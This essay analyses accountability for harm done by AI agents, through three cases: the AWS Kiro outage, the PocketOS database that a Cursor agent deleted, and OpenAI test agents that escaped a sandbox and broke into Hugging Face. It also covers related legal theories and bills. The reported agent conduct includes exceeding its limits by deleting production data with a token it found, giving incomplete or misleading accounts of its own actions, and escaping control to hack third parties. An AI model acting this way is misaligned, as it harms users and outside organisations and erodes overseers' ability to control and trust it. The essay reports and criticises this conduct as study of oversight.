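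Amazon built the agent, owned the cloud it ran on, employed the engineer and investigated the outage. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers need independent ways to test a cloud provider's controls when the provider also supplies much of what those controls govern. By the same reasoning, customers need independent ways to check a provider's investigation of its own outage.

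### What AWS announced a year later

AWS made trust in agents a main theme of re:Invent, its annual conference, in December 2026. Garman told the audience that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would complete a job of 1,000 steps correctly only about 35 per cent of the time, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is closer to 37 per cent.) His calculation assumes that any error ruins the whole job, so it understates the success rate on tasks where the agent can notice and correct a mistake. It may also understate the harm from deletions, because one error can damage things unrelated to the job.

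AWS's main answer was Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's actions against a company's rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network destination, and staff choose which to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures and the agent's past actions.
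3. Software that uses mathematical logic looks for rules that conflict and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach.
4. Staff see what each proposed rule would have blocked in the past, and decide whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight then blocks any action that breaks an approved rule. It does this outside the agent's own program, so the agent can't change the rules.

Greenlight works with Kiro, and a rule against deleting live environments could have prevented the December 2025 deletion. But someone would have had to write that rule and tell the system which environments were live. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice, who spoke for AWS about Greenlight, accepts that its proofs cover only the rules and systems a company has described. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel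 35% dei casi* adds that a proof doesn't show that the software translated the rule correctly from ordinary language.

Bice also described agent safety as a responsibility AWS shares with its customers, because AWS supplies the service and customers choose the rules. This division of work is reasonable, but it also means that if a customer's agent deletes something no rule protected, AWS could again call it user error.

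He would like people to stop approving each action and instead supervise agents whose limits someone has already checked. His company had recently made peer review mandatory. The two policies are compatible if the reviewer checks an agent's permissions and rules before it starts, but they conflict if the reviewer has to check every change.

### Whether AWS records who armed an agent

AWS also announced IAM for Agents, named after its system for managing identities and permissions. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that the service gives an agent its own verifiable identity so that it need not use an employee's permissions. Companies that share credentials with agents often give them too much power and then cannot easily tell whether a person or an agent acted, according to HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개*. Employees had described a similar sharing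 of permissions with Kiro.

With these identities, a company can trace actions to individual agents in CloudTrail, the AWS activity log. The preview version covers agents that run on two AWS services, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. An agent on an engineer's laptop needs a different solution, and Steele (2026) demonstrates one in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. Coding agents usually leave identifying details, such as a session number, on the computer where they run. Steele's method passes those details to the company's login service and from there to CloudTrail. It depends on agents not hiding what they are, and Steele thinks they generally don't.

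These records show which agent acted, and sometimes for whom. Since April 2026, AWS has also offered an access token that identifies both the user and the agent (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026). In the Cost Explorer case, the token would have identified the engineer and Kiro, but not the person who made the engineer's permissions too broad.

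The IAM Credential Broker, another new service, comes closer to recording who gave an agent its access. A user approves the agent's access to an outside application once, and the service renews it until the task is finished, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. The agent can use only that user's permissions, so the record identifies the person who approved the access, but not whoever gave that person the permissions.

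An investigator can often find out separately who changed the permissions, because CloudTrail logs those changes too. The log might show that an administrator expanded a role's permissions in March. It would not show that the administrator knew an agent would use the role, let alone agreed to answer for what the agent did.

None of the services AWS announced appears to require a named person in this sense. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents, as Observer notes. Microsoft's identity service for agents, Entra Agent ID, requires every agent to have a named human sponsor who is accountable for its access, according to the newsletter Agentic Congruence. A sponsor for Kiro would have given the Cost Explorer team someone to question first. Whether it was fair to blame the sponsor would still depend on who had chosen the permissions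 and whether the sponsor could have refused.

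## The deleted PocketOS database and who answers for it

Kiro used permissions that Amazon had at least given to the engineer running it. In April 2026, an AI agent at a small software company deleted a live database using a credential that nobody had meant the agent to have.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, and had set it to run on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company.

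### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

Crane told the story the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, this is what happened on 24 April:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a key or password did not match what the system expected.
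3. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage for a service's data.
4. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.
5. It sent Railway a single deletion command with the token, and Railway carried it out at once.

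The volume held the production database. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

Crane was watching at his computer. He then began getting text messages because systems were going down, he told Aquino for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026), an IBM article. A person on the loop is supposed to intervene, but nobody could have read that command, worked out which database it would affect and stopped it in time.

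On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Where the accounts differ

The rental firms lost about two days of normal service, but probably no records permanently. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the company recovered everything. Crane confirmed the recovery that weekend, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as "apparently in full". HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* put the loss at about three months of data, which is what Crane believed when he wrote his post.

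Accounts differ on how quickly the data was recovered. According to Good Morning America (2026), Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered it within 30 minutes of finding out about the deletion. But in his first post, Crane says he publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, quotes a reply from Cooper, and complains that Railway still had no answer more than 30 hours later. Cooper counted the 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected, which would explain the difference.

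Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site, and that the old route the agent used had made the backups look unavailable. Both could be right, since Railway had a recent copy that Crane could not reach.

The argument about the token is harder to settle. Crane claimed that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab listed narrower ones, limited to a single workspace or project, and said that Crane's covered his entire account. He admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. But the limits he described mostly concern where a token works, and say little about what it can do there. A token for changing the live service's web addresses has to work on the live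 service, so even a narrower one might have been able to delete the volume. Customers were still asking for more restricted keys after the incident, in a help-forum thread that sungkhum started, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

It is also unclear whether staging and production had separate volumes. Aquino reports that a volume had the same name in both, whereas the agent's later explanation raised the possibility that they shared one. If they did, even a token limited to staging might have deleted the live data, and the fault would lie more with how PocketOS had set up its systems.

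Accounts differ on what the agent was asked to do. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* says that its task was to fix the credential mismatch, while Crane says only that it came across one. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Crane's version is probably the best evidence because he was there, although he has an interest in how it sounds. If he did ask the agent to fix the mismatch, looking for another token was closer to what he wanted. None of these accounts says he asked it to delete anything.

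A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes Crane as posting that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode. Cursor markets plan mode as read-only until a person approves the agent's plan. Another commenter thought Crane must be exaggerating, but others said they had seen agents make changes in plan mode. If Crane is right, a control he had switched on failed.

### Why this is harder than an approved change

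At PocketOS, nobody approved the deletion or knowingly gave the agent the power to do it. Crane thought the token could only change web addresses, and he had not given it to the agent. So investigators can't start by asking an engineer what he thought he was approving, or an administrator why the credential he gave the agent was so broad.

This looks like the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The argument for holding a named person answerable seems to fail, because it relied on someone having armed the agent. That argument can still work if leaving a powerful token where the agent could get it counts as arming.

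There is a good reason not to count forgetting about a token as arming an agent: arming matters because it is a decision, and someone who forgets about a token has not made one. Most companies also have old passwords in files. If forgetting about one counted as arming an agent, almost everyone would have armed one, including employees who left before their company had any agents.

But an agent that can read a folder can use any password in it, so whoever gives the agent access to the folder also gives it access to everything those passwords unlock. If an administrator at the booking company carelessly saved a password in a shared folder in 2019, and the engineer let an agent read the folder in 2026, then the engineer, rather than the administrator, gave the agent that access.

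This can be called arming by neglect, where a person unknowingly leaves a power within an agent's reach but would have noticed it if she had taken ordinary care. She owes an explanation, just as she would if she had handed over the credential on purpose. How much blame she deserves depends on how easily she could have found out.

Crane could easily have found out that the agent could reach the token, because he had created it and his company had stored it. It is less clear whether he could have known what the token allowed. He wrote that Railway gave no warning and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. His post also says that Railway's users had been asking for restricted tokens for years, and a commenter on Hacker News took this to mean that he should have known. He may have learned about these requests only after the deletion. Still, he could have asked Railway what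 the token allowed or tried it on an empty project.

Railway was also careless. It issued a token with far broader permissions than the job required, through a process that did not make those permissions clear.

### Five candidates

By April 2026, everyone involved had reason to expect this kind of accident. Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, and HotHardware mentions a case from early 2026 in which a developer blamed Claude for wiping two and a half years of records. Crane lists several accidents with Cursor as evidence against Cursor, but anyone who had read about them beforehand would also have had a reason to keep its agent away from live systems.

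| Candidate | What it controlled | What it could foresee | One change that would have prevented the loss | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, the founder | The task, the files the agent could read, the token, and any backups kept outside Railway | That an agent might delete the wrong thing, though perhaps not that this token allowed it | Keep the token where the agent could not read it | Rebuilt customers' bookings, published his account, contacted lawyers |
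| Cursor, maker of the coding tool | Which commands the agent could run without approval | That its agent might act against instructions, since a staff member had acknowledged a serious bug in plan mode in December 2025 | Block commands to outside services until a person approves them | Had made no statement that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Claude's training, including what it tends to do when a task gets stuck | That Claude might take a destructive shortcut | Train Claude to stop and ask when a credential fails, if the training always worked | Had not yet replied to Live Science's request for comment |
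| Railway, the hosting company | What tokens allowed, how quickly deletions took effect, and the disaster copies | That a program would sooner or later send a deletion by mistake | Delay deletions through the API, as its dashboard already did | Recovered the data, added the delay, promised to review how it presents tokens |
| The agent | The commands it sent | Could have checked which service used the volume | Ask Crane first | Generated an apology when he asked for an explanation |

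Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the loss, so each party can truthfully say that another could have stopped it. Because asking who could have prevented the loss does not help to choose between them, it is more useful to ask how easily each could have acted and how much it would have needed to know beforehand.

On that basis, Crane should answer first to the rental firms, because they paid PocketOS and many had probably never heard of Railway. He should explain why the agent could read a file containing a live token, and why he had no recent backup with another company. The missing backup is the hardest to excuse, because he could have seen the need for one without knowing anything about agents or tokens. Several commenters on Hacker News cited the 3-2-1 rule: keep three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. A nightly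 copy would have limited the loss to a day of bookings, whatever the cause.

Railway should answer for letting one mistaken command take effect immediately. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, so Railway knew that users make this mistake and how to protect them. It extended the delay to the API within days. Abdelwahab also writes that agents had been building on Railway for some time, so Railway can't say it expected only careful engineers to send such commands.

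Crane also wanted Railway to require confirmation for destructive commands. Some programmers on Hacker News found this silly, because an agent that tries to delete a volume will also confirm the deletion. Crane partly anticipated this objection by proposing a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message. Delaying deletion has the advantage that nobody needs to notice the mistake immediately.

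Cursor should explain the difference between what it advertised and what its agent did. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems. If he relied on that promise, his trust was less reckless than it looks. If the agent was in plan mode, Cursor has more to explain about the deletion than Crane does.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is smaller. It could make Claude less likely to look for other credentials when it gets stuck, but it did not choose which files Claude could read or which commands Cursor would run. Crane wrote that he would deal with the model developer's responsibility separately.

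The agent should not answer for anything. A legal commentary on Mondaq takes a similar view, attributing the loss to four human and infrastructure failures. However, it wrongly calls the deletion command unauthenticated. The command carried a valid token, so Railway's servers would have processed it like any other authorised request, which matters for Railway's defence.

### The case for blaming the founder alone

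Many people would reject this division. Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault", 2026) that much of the online reaction went against Crane. He was both the delegator and the operator, a combination that the experiments on blame did not test. Online comments are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they give no sign that people judged him more leniently because he used a machine.

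The critics make a serious argument that only Crane could see the whole arrangement. Railway did not know that an agent would find the token, Cursor did not know that the token was there, and Anthropic knew nothing about PocketOS. Each supplied a part that works well enough in other combinations, and Crane put the parts together. If suppliers had to answer for every dangerous combination, they would have to anticipate everything their customers might do, and customers would have less reason to check. Dividing responsibility among four parties also brings back the problem of many hands, because each can give a partial explanation and leave the rest to someone else.

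This is a good reason for making Crane answer first, but a weaker one for excusing the others. Crane meets most of the six conditions for fair naming, though he did not know the worst that the agent could do and had no time to stop it. Railway did not need to know anything about PocketOS to realise that an instant, irreversible deletion was dangerous, and Cursor did not need to know about the token to make plan mode work. Their explanations concern their own products, which Crane could not inspect. He could have read Railway's documentation more carefully, but he could not have learned about a bug that way.

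The problem of many hands remains, but it would help if Crane's duty to the rental firms included getting explanations from Railway and Cursor and passing them on, so that the firms had to question only one person. Who finally pays is a separate question and may depend on contract terms that shift liability to customers.

### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive command that nobody asked for, and had not read Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many of the headlines featured the confession.

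The text is less complete than it looks. It omits that the agent took a token from an unrelated file, which is arguably the worst thing it did. In the text, the agent also quotes a rule against destructive "git commands" and admits breaking it. But Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a different kind of command. The deletion clearly violated the spirit of the rule, but a careful investigator would have noticed that the wording did not cover it. PocketOS or Cursor might then have to explain why no rule covered the deletion.

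Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) explain in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* why an agent's statements about its own actions are poor evidence. The same statistical process produces a model's output and its comments on that output, so the comments are not an independent check. They call the result a "post-hoc mirage". The question can also influence the answer. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that agents sometimes say what will please the user, and an angry founder who asks why his data has gone is likely to get an apology. Futurism warns that Crane's account of the incident relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

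The Replit case shows the risk of trusting an agent's account of its own accident. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that rolling back the database would not restore the deleted data. He recovered the data anyway, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent.

Several people on Hacker News objected that humans are not much better at explaining their own actions. One cited experiments in which patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres confidently invented reasons for things they had done. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that people are often wrong about their own motives. So the agent's explanation may be nearly as accurate as a person's, and it could be a useful clue.

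A commenter suggested that investigators could test the agent's confession by recreating the staging task with harmless data, running it many times, then changing whatever the agent blamed and running it again. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 20 of 100 runs. If giving it Railway's documentation reduces that to 5 in 100, then not having read the documentation was probably part of the cause. If it still deletes the volume in about 20, that part of the confession was wrong.

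The agent would not be answerable even if its explanation were accurate. If Crane tells the rental firms that he will keep backups with another company, they can check next month, and leave him or take him to court if he lied. He has customers and a reputation to lose, and he will remember what he promised. The agent has nothing to lose, and its apology did not change the model. A new session would start without the apology unless someone saved it and supplied it again.

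Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that assigning accountability to an agent eliminates it. They see this as the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the blame goes to a machine that cannot bear it. Crane mostly avoided this mistake by using the agent's confession against Cursor and Railway and not asking anyone to punish the agent.

Another confession made the news three months later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. The headline quotes the model's report that the database was gone and the model was to blame. The developer could recover only some of the data from backups.

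### What logs can show

Much of what the agent told Crane was about events that computers record.

| What the agent said | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | The full text of the session |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | Cursor's log of the pages and files it opened |
| It did not check whether staging and production shared the volume | The log of its commands, with Railway's records to show whether they did |
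| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing directly, though any reasoning it wrote out before the command would be some evidence |

Railway's records could also show when Crane created the token and what it allowed. Cursor's records could show whether plan mode was on and whether the agent asked for approval. Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn against treating such logs as a view into the agent's mind, and the last row of the table shows why. But the unanswered questions about Crane, Cursor and Railway mostly concern settings and commands.

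Crane's post includes the deletion command and the agent's confession, but not the rest of the session, which would show what he had asked the agent to do and whether Cursor should have stopped the deletion.

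## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face had not given these agents a task or a credential, whereas the car rental firms had chosen PocketOS as their supplier and knew whom to ask. No one has shown that a human ordered the attack.

### What the agents did

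OpenAI had turned down some safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could hack, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's note. The agents escaped from their test environment on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's live systems two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the intruders as its own agents on 21 July. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, later reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

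Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told a panel in Washington that the episode was a training run, not a test of hacking (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). He said the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI scored their work. The difference matters legally because a company that tests for hacking can hardly claim that it did not foresee hacking.

Other developers have had similar accidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its test records and found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents.

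OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour. Its agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

### How far OpenAI has explained itself

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

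A company that publishes its own account chooses which questions to answer, and public accountability requires a forum that can make it answer the others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Senator Josh Hawley has said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the Senate to discuss a hacking incident, according to RedState's opinion piece *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026).

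Australians who use the health website are in a weaker position than either man. They can question their own ministers, but the people who know what the agents did are employees of a company in California.

### Why computer-crime law struggles

The main American law against hacking is the 40-year-old Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also contains three offences that concern damage. The table lists them, paraphrased from the copy of the statute in WIPO Lex, an international collection of laws.

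| Offence | What the offender must do on purpose | Attitude to the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intends the damage |
| Reckless damage | Enter a protected computer without authorisation | Reckless about the damage |
| Damage and loss | Enter a protected computer without authorisation | None required |

A person is reckless, roughly, if he knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway without good reason. In the second offence, recklessness concerns only the damage, and the offender must still have meant to enter the computer. A burglar who carelessly knocks over a vase fits this pattern, but a man whose dog gets out through a gate he left open and breaks a vase in a neighbour's house does not, however careless he was, because he did not mean the dog to go in.

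Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. He thinks the owner is responsible because the owner knew what a tiger might do. Such knowledge is a good reason to make the developers pay for the damage, but it does not show that they intended a break-in.

It is hard to find a person who meant to enter Hugging Face's network in the attack. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official whom Tucker interviewed, sees no sign that the companies directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thinks that even if an agent acted intentionally in some sense, prosecutors would struggle to attribute that intention to the company.

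Courts can attribute intent to a company by treating the knowledge and intent of its people as the company's own, according to the law firm Jones Walker. If an engineer had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, OpenAI might therefore be guilty. But an AI agent is not a person whose intent a court could attribute to the company in this way. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work the firm discusses, call AI systems "phantoms in the legal order" for this reason, and propose attributing their conduct to identifiable people or institutions.

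American agency law, which governs what people do on one another's behalf, does not fill this gap. Dickinson Wright notes that an influential summary of that law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This stops a company from presenting its AI agent as an independent wrongdoer, but on this view the agent also has no intentions that a court could attribute to the company.

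The offence requires intent to enter a computer without authorisation. OpenAI presumably intended its agents to attack targets it had prepared, which it had every right to do. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI intended break-ins because it was testing whether the agents could hack, but an intent to break into those targets does not meet the requirement, even if the agents enter someone else's computer by mistake.

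### Whether reckless testing is enough

Michael Zweiback, a former federal computer crime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more willing to consider charges. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He thinks that if an agent escapes and does substantial damage to other companies, prosecutors have to decide whether to make an example of the developer.

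According to Mondaq's note, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk when it gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting weaknesses in software, deliberately disabled safeguards, and left some connection to the outside world. The note adds that no court has yet ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

It offers two precedents, but both are weaker than they look because neither involved a program that chose a target nobody had given it. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. He had designed it to enter other people's computers, though. In *Bowen v Porsche*, a court in Georgia decided in 2021 that car owners had adequately alleged intent after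 a remote software update caused damage that Porsche had not meant to cause. But Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars.

Suppose the booking company's agent, told to free some disk space, breaks into a supplier's server, moves files onto it and crashes it. If the engineer told the agent to use the server without permission, he has probably committed a crime. If no one at the company had reason to expect a break-in, he has not. The law is uncertain if he knew the agent had broken into other servers twice before and ran it again with no new limits. He was then plainly reckless, but it is doubtful whether he intentionally entered the supplier's server.

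OpenAI's position depends partly on which of these descriptions fits it best. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and misusing other people's systems. Ignoring them would be much worse. Independent researchers have also tied a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. That attack could have served as a warning only if someone at OpenAI knew before July whose agents were behind it.

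I think a prosecutor might well prove recklessness and still lose, because the statute also requires an intentional entry. A court could stretch the law to cover an entry that a company knowingly risked, but criminal courts have good reason to be wary of this, because people need to be able to tell from a law's wording what it forbids.

Federal officials have given mixed signals about whether they will try to prosecute. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 telling the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to illegally enter or damage computers. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, which hardly anyone accuses OpenAI of doing.

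### Suing the company instead

A civil claim usually requires proving less than a criminal charge does. According to Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official who spoke to the panel that Keith covered, a victim suing for negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. The victim doesn't have to show that the company wanted the break-in. Rieke said lawyers would pursue the company, not the model.

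The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI before California did. Its suit relies on the state's computer-crime statute and Unfair Competition Law. LASST argues that OpenAI cannot escape the consequences of unsafe conduct by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit and cites its published report, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards. Dickinson Wright points out that state computer-crime laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct, so the computer-crime claim may face the same difficulty as a federal prosecution.

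California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Bonta bases the suit on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he can focus on what OpenAI did and told the public, and does not need to prove that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face.

The complaint contains several allegations, none of which a court has tested:

- OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while its agents were escaping.
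- It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and admitted this to the attorney general's office.
- Agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.
- The company obstructed the state's investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

The figure of 80 is higher than anything OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR, but outsiders can learn little from it about how serious the incidents were. A "loss of control" might mean anything from a message on a forbidden website to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

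The two legal theories have different weak points. The claim about misleading the public depends on comparing OpenAI's assurances with what its staff knew at the time, much of which can be done from documents. The public nuisance claim requires, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or a passable road. California cites possible attacks on power grids, emergency services, hospitals and banks, which would affect the public but have not happened. The best-documented victim so far is one company.

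Pusateri has replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has found. This might persuade people that California should sue the others too, but it is a poor defence of OpenAI's testing, because developers should expect a problem that is common across the industry. It is a stronger defence for the period before July, when developers may not have known how common the problem was.

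California is asking the court to stop the practices it is suing over and to order OpenAI to pay. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes the payment as financial penalties, while NPR describes it as damages. Penalties would go to the state, so even if California wins, Hugging Face and the people who use the health databases may have to bring their own claims.

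### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill to close the gap in the hacking law. MeriTalk summarises it in *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The headline is misleading, because the bill would make people and companies liable, not the agents.

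| | Operators, who run an agent | Developers, who build one |
|---|---|---|
| What they must know | That they are running the agent | That it can hack, or facts that should have told them so |
| What must go wrong | The agent "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss | They fail to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| What they face | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provisions | Criminal and civil liability |

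Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer from committing hacking offences. Hawley has said the bill would increase criminal penalties.

The bill would remove the requirement of an intentional break-in for developers. OpenAI could not deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The same will be true of any developer that tests its models properly. Almost every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a jury that has just heard about an escape will find it hard to believe they were.

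Prosecutors can also use the phrase "had reason to know" to convict a developer that was merely careless about finding out what its agent could do. Duff's objection to punishing people without fault does not quite apply, because carelessness is a fault, but a criminal conviction is a severe way to condemn it.

The rule for operators is odder because, in MeriTalk's summary, it depends on whether the agent acts recklessly. Recklessness normally means that a person saw a risk and took it, and a court would have to work out what that means for a language model. In a Washington Post article, Hawley described a clearer rule that would make users liable when they deploy agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The difference would matter to the booking company's engineer if he asked for disk space after careful tests and the agent then broke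 into the supplier's server. He would not have been reckless, but someone could say that the agent was.

RedState objects that liability this heavy would slow American developers competing with China. It also compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. That comparison fits when a criminal directs an agent to attack a bank, since the criminal is the person to punish. In the Hugging Face case, no criminal was directing the agents, so a better comparison would be a car that drives itself out of the factory during a test and crashes into a shop.

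Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, and according to RedState it is unlikely to advance before this Congress ends in January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and the White House has preferred a voluntary agreement with the developers. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed that agreement's "morally binding" promises because a company could stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

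Even if the bill passes, it will not help with most of the harm that agents do to infrastructure, because it concerns hacking. The agents that deleted Crane's database and, in the running example, the clinics' appointments used working credentials on services their own companies used, as did Kiro.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

For those accidents, the California law AB 316 may matter more. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

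The section expressly lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove negligence. Some people describe the section as making companies liable for whatever their AI does, which greatly overstates its effect. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

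Suppose the clinics sue the booking company in California for 100,000 dollars. The company cannot argue in its defence that the agent deleted the database on its own. It may still argue that the agent's developer gave no warning about such mistakes, and a jury might then put 30 per cent of the fault on the developer. It may also argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent confusing those two databases.

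This last argument could bring back much of what AB 316 excludes. "The agent acted on its own" and "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" are different claims in law, but a lawyer can use much the same evidence for both. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and would presumably use those words to argue that it could not have foreseen the behaviour. The argument should weaken with every published accident. After PocketOS, a company will find it hard to convince a court that it could not have foreseen an agent deleting the wrong database.

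AB 316 also makes companies more answerable in a way that has little to do with money. A company that can't blame its agent has to talk about its own decisions, including the facts the clinics want, such as who gave the agent a credential and who tested it.

### Liability for defective software in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

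However, the Directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not data that people use for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not claim under it, and neither could the clinics for their calendar. A patient might have a claim if she became seriously ill because her appointment disappeared, though she would have to show that the agent was defective.

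That could be difficult. An agent that mistakes a live database for an old copy has made an error, but developers warn that agents make mistakes, and the administrator could have issued a credential that did not permit deletion. A court might decide that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect and that the booking company misused it. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model. A model that a company has never put on the market or into service probably falls outside the Directive.

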